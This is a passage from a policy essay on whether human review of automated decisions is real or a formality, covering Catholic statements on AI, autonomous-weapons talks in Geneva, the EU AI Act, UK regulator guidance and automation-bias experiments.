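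### What a church's name adds

A church's approval of a review process may carry more weight than an agency's praise for its own, because the agency has an obvious interest and the church usually has no contract to win. A legislator could say that the pope asks for a human final decision and that the bill provides one. Opponents would then have to explain why a bill that seems to follow the pope's principle falls short of it. Religious authority could therefore help a token human review make automation seem acceptable, though none of the experiments tested a religious endorsement.

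The Catholic Church has associated its name with technology companies more directly. American technology companies and the Vatican first made contact in 2016 or 2017, according to an interview in AEI's *How the Vatican is shaping the ethics of artificial intelligence*. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020, with IBM and Microsoft as its first signatories. Two dozen other companies and organisations supported the call over the next three years or so, as the USCCB's *North Star* reported. Representatives of the three Abrahamic religions signed it in January 2023. The Holy See Press Office (2024) announced an addendum on generative AI at a further event in Hiroshima in July 2024.

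Signatories commit to transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Fortune (2020) predicted that critics would find these principles vague and hard to enforce. It also noted that Microsoft and IBM belonged to another ethics partnership, which some critics had accused of using its influence to weaken regulation. The same week, Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) quoted Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who warned of "a trap of ethics-washing" in AI guidelines generally and called for binding policies. The Next Web's article on the Vatican's plan also reported accusations that companies use such programmes to deflect criticism and hold off regulators.

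When the networking company Cisco joined the Rome Call, its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, said that the principles "align with Cisco's core belief" about trust in technology, as Catholic News Agency reported. A company whose beliefs already match the principles can sign without changing anything it does, and can still mention the Vatican to its customers. But praise from a signatory doesn't prove that the call led any customer to buy a product or any legislator to drop an objection. The six principles also don't include a human final decision. The Rome Call is therefore evidence that companies value religious approval, but only indirect evidence about what happens when a church demands a human reviewer.

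Whittaker is a technology critic, not a theologian, and she was criticizing company guidelines. Filipović, a Catholic ethicist who found too little about politics in *Antiqua et Nova*, comes close to making the charge from inside the Church, but he doesn't accuse the Vatican of making automation respectable. Francis came closer when he warned that judges may in effect let a machine make the final decision, but he blamed the way courts use the programs, not the demand for a human decision.

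### The same words in a critic's hands

Defenders of the religious texts can answer that critics of AI quote popes too. In January 2023, Francis told the Rome Call's own supporters, an audience the signatories' critics would have liked to reach, that it is "not acceptable" to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm (L'Osservatore Romano, *The life and future of a human being must not be left*, 2023). A disability group fighting the benefits agency could put his sentence on a placard, and a Catholic legislator might find it harder to dismiss than a study of error rates.

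The reply has force because a moral demand gives people a standard to hold an institution to. RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020) suggested that sceptics might repeat Stalin's supposed question about how many divisions the pope has. A pope cannot fine an agency, but he can embarrass it, and more easily if it has publicly accepted his principle.

Whether the embarrassment works depends on what counts as entrusting a decision to an algorithm. The agency will say that it has entrusted nothing, because a claims officer approves every refusal. The disability group needs a text that treats a refusal approved without being read as the machine's decision. *Antiqua et Nova* helps somewhat because it calls for human judgment as well as human responsibility, but a hurried legislator can quote only the part about responsibility. A single sentence of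 British law now makes any decision without meaningful human involvement an automated decision, whoever signed it. If a church said the same, the agency would find it much harder to use the church's demand to justify its own practice.

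## The case for banning delegation in some domains

If the law treats a refusal as the machine's decision when the claims officer didn't read it, the benefits agency can't present it as the officer's decision, but it can still use the program. Some people would go further and forbid institutions to leave certain decisions to a system at all. There are two quite different arguments for such a ban.

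One argument for a ban is that some decisions are wrong to delegate however well the system performs. A state that imprisons a guilty man without trying him wrongs him, even if it has never imprisoned an innocent person this way. Anyone who sees killing by machines the same way will still object to it if better software lowers the error rate.

The other argument rests on a prediction that human review will fail. If reviewers in some field miss most of the system's errors, nobody will pay for the time they would need to catch them, and the errors end or ruin lives, then requiring review will do little to protect people, and only a ban will work. Each of these claims needs evidence, and the argument no longer holds if the reviewers improve or the errors become rare.

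The two arguments also support different prohibitions. The objection of principle no longer applies once a person really decides, even if she has a machine's advice. The prediction is about people who already have that advice, so a ban that still let an official consult the system and then sign the decision would not prevent the predicted failure.

### Leo XIV on lethal decisions

Religious arguments for a ban are most developed for weapons. In paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, so it cannot be reduced to calculation. He concludes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". The American bishops quote this sentence in their background paper, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026).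 This argument from principle rests on conscience, so it applies even to a weapon that never hits the wrong person. Nass (2026) takes the same view in *Machines must never decide over life and death*.

Leo also predicts, in the same paragraph, that AI will bring about conflict more quickly and lower the threshold for violence. According to Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, he writes that the "growing ease" of deploying autonomous weapons makes war more likely and that this violates the principle of armed force as a last resort.

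The USCCB lists the requirements in paragraph 200 as a clear chain of responsibility leading to a human person, human control over lethal force, and a shared international framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians. On the second requirement, Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Leo's wording that the decision to use lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes". An officer who approves a target because a system named it, with no way of seeing why, has arguably relied on an opaque process even though the process was not fully automated.

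On 30 October 2026, about two weeks before governments met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, Leo XIV (2026) asked for human oversight and for a ban in consecutive sentences of *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. He said that any decision to use force, or one that affects a person's life or freedom, always requires "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", in the English version quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. (The Italian word translated as "oversight" is *controllo*, which can mean either control or checking.) He then said that "for this reason" AI must be "disarmed", and he encouraged the states going to Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning these weapons.

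The ban follows from the oversight requirement, as the words "For this reason" show. A weapon that picks and strikes its own targets cannot meet that requirement, so states should prohibit it. In February, the Holy See's representative had already called for both human control over the use of force and a moratorium, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

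Leo's other examples in the address were lists of suspects and border-control databases, which he said risk reducing a person to a piece of data. He introduced them by saying that certain decisions must never be delegated, but he did not ask states to ban either. He required only human oversight for them, so the charge that such oversight excuses automation applies in full.

### The fourteen scholars

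The most explicit version of the argument from principle is in a brief supporting Anthropic, an AI developer, in its lawsuit against the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and it sued after the department labelled it a supply chain risk. Fourteen scholars, signing as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), filed the brief with a federal appeals court on 16 March.

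The scholars start from the Catholic conditions for fighting justly, which require an attack to be proportionate to a legitimate military goal and to respect the immunity of noncombatants. They hold that a human has to make a "particular judgment" on each point, because such judgments are "prudential—not mere pattern matching". On this view, an attack directed by a machine fails the conditions by definition, whoever it hits, because no human has made those judgments.

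The scholars add, as less authoritative reasons, that autonomous weapons obscure who is responsible and speed up military decisions, perhaps until no human could take part. Charles Camosy, one of the brief's principal authors, said in The Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents* that he doubts whether an attack by an autonomous drone swarm is properly called war, since in the tradition, war is a human enterprise.

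The scholars also distinguish their position from that of the company they supported. Anthropic objected that present systems are not reliable enough, a problem that better engineering could solve. Brian Green, who also co-wrote the brief, told Crux that Anthropic had not completely rejected such weapons for the future, whereas the Catholic Church has, so "at some point" the two may disagree.

How much the argument proves depends on what counts as a particular judgment. A commander who fires a missile at a building has judged that attack, but one who releases a swarm over a strait for an hour, knowing that only warships sail there at night, has also made a judgment, though not about each strike. The scholars would presumably call the second judgment too general, but they don't say how specific a judgment must be. They object to weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human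 oversight". Their conclusion is certain only because this definition excludes every case where a human might be judging well enough.

### What Geneva decided

The Geneva meeting was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts or bans particular weapons. In August the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states to use the meeting to start negotiating binding rules. Silverman reported their warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously.

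The Holy See submitted a working paper asking for an immediate moratorium while states negotiated, and then for a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). The prohibition would cover weapons that target human beings or "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Holy See argued, much as the scholars did, that judging proportionality and distinguishing soldiers from civilians require human virtues that nothing can replace.

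Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). But the Geneva talks work by consensus, and the United States and Russia resisted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft would have committed states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

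The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called this a significant step forward, with some justification. The previous mandate asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), and diplomats may now draft the instrument itself. But any one state can still stop them, and Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. This doesn't settle whether religious bodies should meanwhile accept less than a ban.

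### Delegation and the token human

Even if the majority had won, an army could have escaped the ban in the same way that the benefits agency escaped the protesters. Ziegler describes the weapons those states wanted to ban as ones that can kill "without a human giving the final order to fire", so the ban would again have required a human final decision. An army could comply by having a lieutenant at a screen confirm every target the system picks. If she has four seconds for each one and no other source of information, the system still chooses who dies. AI-assisted targeting in Gaza has already raised this worry about real officers.

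Diplomats have tried to define prohibited weapons so that a token human role doesn't exempt them. In one UN statement, the Holy See welcomed a proposal to prohibit weapons "that operate without human control or supervision", a wording that might be satisfied by someone who only watches the screen. On 24 October 2025, the Holy See (2025) used stricter wording, objecting to weapons without "meaningful human control and oversight". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that one delegation at the 2026 talks wanted to prohibit systems that don't *allow for* meaningful control. An army could comply with that rule by buying a weapon that allows such control, even if it never gave operators time to exercise it.

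American policy has a similar gap. It requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a 2018 government paper quoted by Crux calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Looking only at the lieutenant may also be a mistake. Balthasar (2026), in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, argues that oversight has to cover a system's whole lifecycle, not just the moment of attack. Engineers may have decided years earlier which patterns of movement mark someone as a fighter, and the lieutenant cannot revisit that decision in four seconds.

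The Holy See's November proposal looks more promising because it depends on whom the weapon targets, and putting the lieutenant at the screen doesn't change that. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), likewise recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". But both proposals concern *autonomous* weapons, usually defined as those that strike without human intervention. Such a ban would still cover a weapon if an officer only watches and could abort the strike, though it may not cover one if she clicks to approve the strike, because approval counts as intervention.

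### Three things a ban can forbid

A legislature or a treaty can forbid a system to decide alone, but the lieutenant's approval satisfies that ban unless the law also states what she must see and do before her approval counts. A law that states this requires substantive oversight and penalizes its absence. It may well be a good law, but it cannot help where substantive oversight is out of reach, and those are the cases where the prediction that reviewers will fail was the reason for a ban.

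Instead of requiring a human final decision, a rule can forbid people to use the system's advice in a given domain. A judge who may not see a risk score cannot rubber-stamp it, and an inspector only has to check whether she saw the score, which is much easier than checking how she reasoned. People can still evade the ban by exploiting what counts as "advice". A clerk might use the program to sort the files, so that the judge learns the score from the order of the pile. The ban also deprives careful judges of a tool they would have used well.

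A ban can also forbid the practice itself, whoever carries it out. The ICRC cites the treaty's protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibited them before their use became widespread. Using such a laser is illegal whether a machine aims it or a soldier does after an hour's careful thought, so an army gains nothing by adding a soldier. The equivalent here would be a ban on any weapon whose software picks out people as targets, even if an officer confirms each one. It would apply to the lieutenant's case and to much of what armies now regard as decision support.

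Adding a token human is enough to get around a ban on machines deciding alone. It weakens a ban on machine advice only slightly, and it doesn't affect a ban on a practice. But this last ban holds up only because it is no longer about delegation and applies whoever makes the decision. It therefore needs a reason why the practice is wrong even when a person does it conscientiously, and the argument from conscience doesn't provide one.

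### Europe's list of prohibited practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, mostly bans practices. One is social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treats them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. Another is using software to infer employees' or students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Neither ban has an exemption for human review, so an employer cannot make an emotion detector lawful by having a manager confirm its results.

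The Act also forbids the use of AI to predict that someone will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. "Solely" refers here to the evidence, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to the absence of a person. The prohibition doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime, so the police need such facts and can't rely on an extra signature instead. Legislators could apply the same rule to the benefits office by making a refusal invalid unless the officer states evidence for it other than the program's output.

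Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing an imminent attack. In those cases, no decision that harms someone legally may rest solely on the system's output. An inattentive officer could satisfy that rule on paper, so the exceptions bring back the problem of human approval that is only a formality.

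The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so none of this applies to weapons. It also doesn't ban AI in asylum cases or in the courts, but classes many uses there as "high-risk" and requires human oversight. European legislators therefore banned only practices they thought society could do without, and relied on human reviewers for some of the gravest decisions that states have to make.

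### Which other decisions qualify

Leo's phrase "lethal or otherwise irreversible" leaves open which other decisions it covers. The table compares four decisions on his two criteria, as well as on loss of liberty and the need for mercy.

| Decision | Can it kill? | Can anyone undo it? | Does it cost liberty? | Does it call for mercy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | Only with a death penalty | An appeal can shorten a sentence but not return time served | Yes | Yes |
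| Refusing asylum | Yes, if persecutors are waiting | Rarely, after deportation | Often, through detention | Less than it calls for accuracy |
| Removing a child | Rarely, though leaving a child at home can | Partly, but adoption is usually final | Not in the usual sense, but it divides a family | Yes, for parents who may change |
| Ending life support | Yes | No | No | Yes, within the patient's wishes |

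A ban based on irreversibility alone would cover too much. Nobody can give back the month the disabled man goes without care, or the month a rejected job applicant spends unemployed. Since Leo puts the word beside "lethal", he more plausibly means harm on a comparable scale. Deportation to a persecutor and ending life support meet that standard, and a long prison sentence arguably does too.

In several of these domains, only one of the two possible mistakes is irreversible. If an asylum office wrongly grants protection, it can usually reopen the case, but if it wrongly deports someone, it may never find her again. That suggests a one-sided ban, under which a program may grant claims but never refuse them. The benefits agency could adopt the same rule immediately. However, an officer who receives only the claims the program did not grant will guess how it rated them. The office could reduce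 this problem by mixing in some claims the program would have granted. A one-sided rule doesn't work for child protection, because leaving a child with a violent parent can be as irreversible as removing her from a loving one.

The right kind of ban also differs by domain. Courts must go on sentencing people, so the practice itself can't be banned, but the argument from mercy makes a good case for banning risk scores. In end-of-life care, it would be a mistake to ban forecasts of how long a patient is likely to live. A forecast may help her family and doctor decide well, and the doctor usually has time to question it, so it is enough to forbid the system to decide alone. For asylum and child removal, the choice between banning a program's advice and requiring better review depends mostly on whether caseworkers catch the program's errors, which is a factual question that the argument from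 principle cannot settle.

### If machines would kill fewer people

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons might eventually behave more humanely than soldiers. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin's standard is that machines commit fewer violations of the laws of war than people do. He has supported a moratorium until they meet it, but not a permanent ban.

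Rabbi Nevins comes closest to him among the religious writers, suggesting that more consistent machines might be "arguably mandatory". Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, objects to the encyclical more cautiously. He argues that democracies must be ready to use AI in war to protect the same human dignity that Leo defends. He disputes Leo's view that just war theory is outdated, and wants to keep developing AI-enhanced military capabilities with much stronger guardrails. Someone could accept all of that and still insist that a human authorise each killing.

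One reply to Arkin is that fewer civilian deaths per strike doesn't mean fewer deaths overall. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths in each strike and an army strikes three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. This is Leo's worry about the threshold for violence, and the Holy See added in its working paper that opposing algorithms might interact and escalate a conflict beyond anyone's control. The ICRC observes that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought civilians widespread devastation rather than better outcomes. These are reasons to doubt Arkin's case, but they don't refute it, because he was describing machines built to refuse unlawful orders, not the ones armies have bought so far.

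Andrew Walker, a Southern Baptist ethicist, would dispute Arkin's view that a machine's freedom from the strain of killing is an advantage. He writes in National Review that killing places a heavy psychological burden on soldiers, and that a system that never feels this burden "can never be humane in the way that matters". Walker thinks the burden helps to restrain war. Arkin could answer that soldiers under this strain sometimes shoot civilians.

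If Arkin turned out to be right about the numbers, more people would die under a ban based on principle, and its defenders should admit that. The scholars' position commits them to a ban even then, because they reject the weapons "by definition". The additional deaths would not by themselves prove them mistaken, since Catholic ethics has long held that nobody may do wrong to achieve a good result. Those who want a ban only because oversight fails would have to change their minds.

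Some of the harm a ban causes is avoidable. A ban limited to weapons that target people still lets a ship shoot down incoming missiles automatically, where a human might be too slow to save the crew. In civilian life, the one-sided rule lets an asylum office clear the obvious approvals quickly and spare those applicants years of waiting. But a broad ban on advice in sentencing would also remove any score that might have led a nervous judge to release someone, so that person could stay in prison because of a rule meant to protect others.

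## The case for making the human decision real

Some people accept what the critics say about rubber stamps but still want to keep the reviewer. If the claims officer approves refusals unread, they blame the way the agency designed her job and want it redesigned. Public defense has a similar problem. Since 1963, poor defendants facing serious charges in American state courts have had a right to a lawyer at public expense, yet many public defenders have more clients than they can properly represent. Reformers demand more lawyers and smaller caseloads. Hardly anyone proposes abolishing the right, since a defendant with no lawyer would be even worse off.

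The parallel holds if the agency is going to use the program anyway, because an applicant is better off with an officer who catches a few mistakes than with nobody. But if the legislature approved the program only because it was promised that an officer would check it, the program might not exist without that promise. People who want to keep the officer answer that the agency should make sure the officer really does check it, under conditions that somebody outside the agency can verify.

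### Conditions an inspector could check

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists detailed conditions for human reviewers in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), updated in March. The reviewer has to meet these conditions in every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should keep a record of what she did.

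The officer needs the power to change the outcome. The ICO expects her to have the discretion and authority to alter a decision, and to use them before the organisation applies it. Lord Holmes of Richmond made a similar point in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, about staff who explain automated decisions to the public. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), the official record, he said the measure would have "absolutely no teeth" unless these staff had training, capability and authority. An inspector could log in to a copy of the agency's system, reject a recommendation and see whether the applicant's care continues. The inspector could also check the time stamps, because the officer had no power over a refusal if the letter went out before she opened the file.

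Power is of little use to an officer who cannot see what the program missed, so she also needs access to the evidence. The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which a human resources manager warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. But if the clock is wrong, the data she reviews will be wrong too, and she will need other evidence, such as the employee's own account, to find the fault. An inspector can compare everything the applicants sent in a sample of closed cases with what appeared on the officer's screen, to find omissions such as a doctor's letter lost in a data transfer.

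Reviewers also need time and skill. The ICO wants them to understand a system's logic, limitations and risks, but its list of conditions doesn't include how long they should have for each case. Time is the easiest condition to measure, because most software records when an officer opens a file and when she decides. The inspector could ask experienced officers to read some files at their own pace, then compare their times with those in the log. Skill is harder to check. A training certificate proves only attendance, so the inspector would have to test officers on files with known errors. Lord Knight of Weymouth argued in the same debate that the people who oversee AI should not themselves be managed by algorithms. An officer whose targets are set by one program may have little time to question the recommendations of another.

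An officer should also be able to disagree with the system without being penalized, even in small ways. Allegheny County, whose child-welfare program featured in Green's case against human oversight, requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green lists this requirement among the measures that researchers should evaluate, and it may well prevent careless or prejudiced overrides. But if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a supervisor's approval, a tired officer will tend to agree. An inspector can count the steps each choice requires and check whether officers with high override rates received worse appraisals. The agency could reduce the imbalance by asking for written reasons either way.

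An officer could have all of this and still click through the cases without thinking about them, so she must also intend to judge each one. The Bishop of Hereford told the Lords in January 2026 that decisions about assisted dying would need intelligence, wisdom and love. Following Thomas Aquinas, he defined love as willing "the good of the other". Church in Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) reproduces his speech.

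An inspector cannot observe love, but can find evidence that an officer intends to judge. The agency could have the officer record a provisional decision before she sees the program's recommendation, which Green says can improve how people work with algorithms. If she then abandons her view every time the program disagrees, she is probably deferring to it. Her written reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be, because a language model can write them for her. The inspector might learn more by asking her about a case she decided that morning.

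### Article 14 and its delay

The European Union has put some of these conditions into law. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include programs that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

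Few laws name a psychological bias, but being aware of a bias does little to correct it. The claims officer may know that people defer to computers and still defer to hers. A manufacturer might claim to comply by displaying a warning above the approve button. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or expressly protects an officer who disagrees, though a court might read both requirements into the duty to support her.

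Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, which could wrongly detain someone because of a false match.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and EU ministers adopted a delay in June 2026, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the benefits program, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).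 Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight as one of the high-risk obligations.

Legislators delayed the requirements so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. That is a fair reason, because a manufacturer can't easily tell without a standard whether a warning above the button amounts to effective oversight. But the delay also gives agencies sixteen more months to install programs and settle into routines without meeting the duty.

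### Proof before purchase

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in a written report and then get public approval. He rejects both dropping human oversight and banning all government algorithms.

The report would begin with red lines, which are uses that violate fundamental rights no matter how accurate the software is or how well people supervise it. Green counts police facial recognition among them. If the tool crosses no red line, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, transparent tests show the algorithm can be trusted. Green uses the two answers to work out who should decide.

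| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only a human, with the algorithm involved only as far as research shows it helps | Only a human |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only a human, with the algorithm involved only as far as research shows it helps |

Green's scheme conflicts with the religious demand when a reliable algorithm applies fixed rules. He would let the algorithm decide in such cases, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. For example, a pension increase that depends only on age and past contributions affects someone's livelihood, but Green would presumably see no need for an officer to approve it.

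If people are to share the work, the agency has to show that they can. Green suggests testing the arrangement in a laboratory, first on laypeople and then on the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if it improved their decisions and they could oversee it as expected. The agency would then keep monitoring them, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test before deployment. Under his proposal, the benefits agency would have to test the program with its claims officers before using it. If they missed most of its errors, the agency could not offer their review as a safeguard.

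The public, or a body that answers to it, would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model for cities is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. Departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt the existing procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

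This would stop the benefits agency from saving its plan just by adding an officer with two buttons, but two problems would remain. Officers who know they are in a trial probably read more carefully than they will in their ordinary work, so the later monitoring is important. A majority can also approve a formula that cuts care for a small minority of disabled people, unless the formula crosses one of the red lines.

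### What popes and bishops have asked of lawmakers

Leo XIV's most direct appeal to legislators is closer to Green's proposal than to a rule about signatures. On 21 August 2026 he spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network, which offers Christians in public office religious formation and expert education (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, Pope Leo tells lawmakers*). He quoted the encyclical's call for "robust legal frameworks", "independent oversight", well-informed users, and politicians who accept their share of the responsibility (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). He wanted oversight at local, national and international levels and open discussion of the ethics behind AI systems, but he did not ask the legislators to require a human final decision.

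Leo uses "oversight" to mean institutions supervising the systems themselves, while in most of the policies Green surveyed it means an official checking an output. Such institutions could change the benefits agency's harsh formula, which the claims officer has no power to change.

Leo goes further than Green on participation. The encyclical objects to confining communities to "mere oversight" of standards that others have set, whereas under Green's main proposal the public responds to a plan the agency has already written. Green adds that people should ideally help choose which uses are worth exploring. But Green is more specific about power, since his agency cannot use the program without approval and evidence about its reviewers. Leo's address proposes neither a veto nor a test, so an agency could consult disability groups and then go ahead regardless of their views.

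Some of the Church of England bishops who sit in the House of Lords have raised human review in debates on bills. In May 2025 the Bishop of Lichfield spoke on a bill that would have banks flag accounts whose owners might be breaking the rules for receiving benefits. He welcomed the government's promise of human intervention but asked how it would ensure this, and whether a person would make the initial decision to investigate (Church in Parliament, *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill*, 2025). Baroness Sherlock, the minister, replied that a human being would make that decision, and that an official would make any decision affecting someone's benefits. She also promised that officials would look at possible fraud or error "comprehensively", which they can do only if they have enough time.

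The Bishop of Hereford made his remarks about love in a debate on an amendment to keep AI out of assisted dying altogether. He called the amendment "too blunt an instrument" because AI tools often read scans at least as well as clinicians do. He wanted to keep diagnostic tools and exclude general-purpose AI, "still to be developed", from the decision. His distinction depends on the type of AI rather than its effect on the decision. Under the bill, a patient qualifies only if doctors expect her to die within six months, so if they defer to a narrow tool that predicts survival, it could come close to determining who qualifies.

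The Archbishop of Canterbury, Sarah Mullally, opened a wider debate on AI on 5 June 2026. In Hansard's *House of Lords* (2026), she quotes Leo's encyclical and asks for technology to be developed "with us, and for us, at a human pace", and for communities and faith groups to be involved in the discussion. Like Leo, she does not say whether those communities could refuse a system.

### Who pays for a real reviewer

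In the debate on the fraud bill, Baroness Stedman-Scott, a Conservative, said she expected banks to send many thousands of alerts, each of which a person would have to check. She complained that the government had published no assessment of what this extra work would cost.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government estimate that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, a major British benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The ICO expects the organisations using automated decisions to bear the costs of compliance, such as vetting suppliers, testing for fairness and keeping records.

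An agency that bought a program to save labour therefore has to give up some of the saving, though not necessarily all of it. If the program collects documents and grants the obvious claims, officers can spend the hours this frees reviewing the proposed refusals. But a finance director who has already cut those hours from the budget will have to find the money again, and careful review takes many more hours than a glance at the screen.

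The agency may instead meet the conditions only on paper. In a survey the ICO cites, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. Yet many of the employers in the ICO's recruitment inquiry probably had no meaningful human involvement in some of their decisions. The survey covered many kinds of AI, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but they suggest that regulators should inspect organisations rather than take their word. DLA Piper reads the recruitment report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow.

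Outsiders would struggle to do the checking themselves. British central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence their decisions in a register, which listed more than 100 systems by November 2025. But according to the ICO, the register typically leaves out how many cases the tools process, so a disability group cannot use it to work out how long an officer has for each file.

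The legal standard could also become weaker. Britain's new data law lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. Lord Knight worried that without clear rules, organisations would have to judge this case by case and might face action later for getting it wrong. A precise regulation would help an honest agency, but a minister under pressure to cut spending could write one that a reviewer could satisfy with a brief glance.

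Strict conditions might lead an agency to drop the reviewer. British law now lets many organisations automate decisions openly, so an agency that finds real review too expensive could admit that its program decides and offer applicants a human only when they object. The rules are tighter for health data, so an agency deciding on home care would generally need the applicant's explicit consent or a law authorising the decision in the public interest. This is more honest than employing a token officer, but it gives up the human final decision that the conditions were meant to make real.

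The right to a lawyer is a discouraging precedent, since the law has recognized it for more than sixty years and some public defenders still lack time to prepare. An agency is more likely to keep the conditions if breaking them costs it money. A legislature could provide that an applicant's care continues until an officer has properly reviewed the proposed refusal, so that during a backlog the agency pays for the care and the applicant doesn't go without it. Managers would then have a reason to hire enough officers, but also a reason to rush the existing ones. An inspector would need the time logs and a sample of files to tell which they had done.

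## Can a reviewer catch the system's errors?

An inspector can confirm that the claims officer had time, evidence and authority, but these help an applicant only if the officer notices when the program is wrong. Researchers can test whether people notice such errors by giving them a task and a machine's advice, making some of the advice wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. The participants usually have the relevant information, and nobody punishes them for disagreeing, so in those respects they are better off than many officials. But they also know that no real patient or applicant will suffer if they are careless.

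### Missing a problem and following bad advice

This research began in aviation, where psychologists in the 1990s studied how people used automated aids on simulated flights. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

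In one experiment, 80 students monitored gauges and a map, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Still, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84.

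The claims officer in a benefits office can make both errors. She makes a commission error if she approves a wrongful refusal. If the program awards a man ten hours of care when the rules entitle him to twenty, and nothing marks the award as doubtful, she may make an omission error by letting it pass. The recent experiments mostly concern commission errors, so they are a better guide to the first case than the second.

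### Doctors who receive wrong advice

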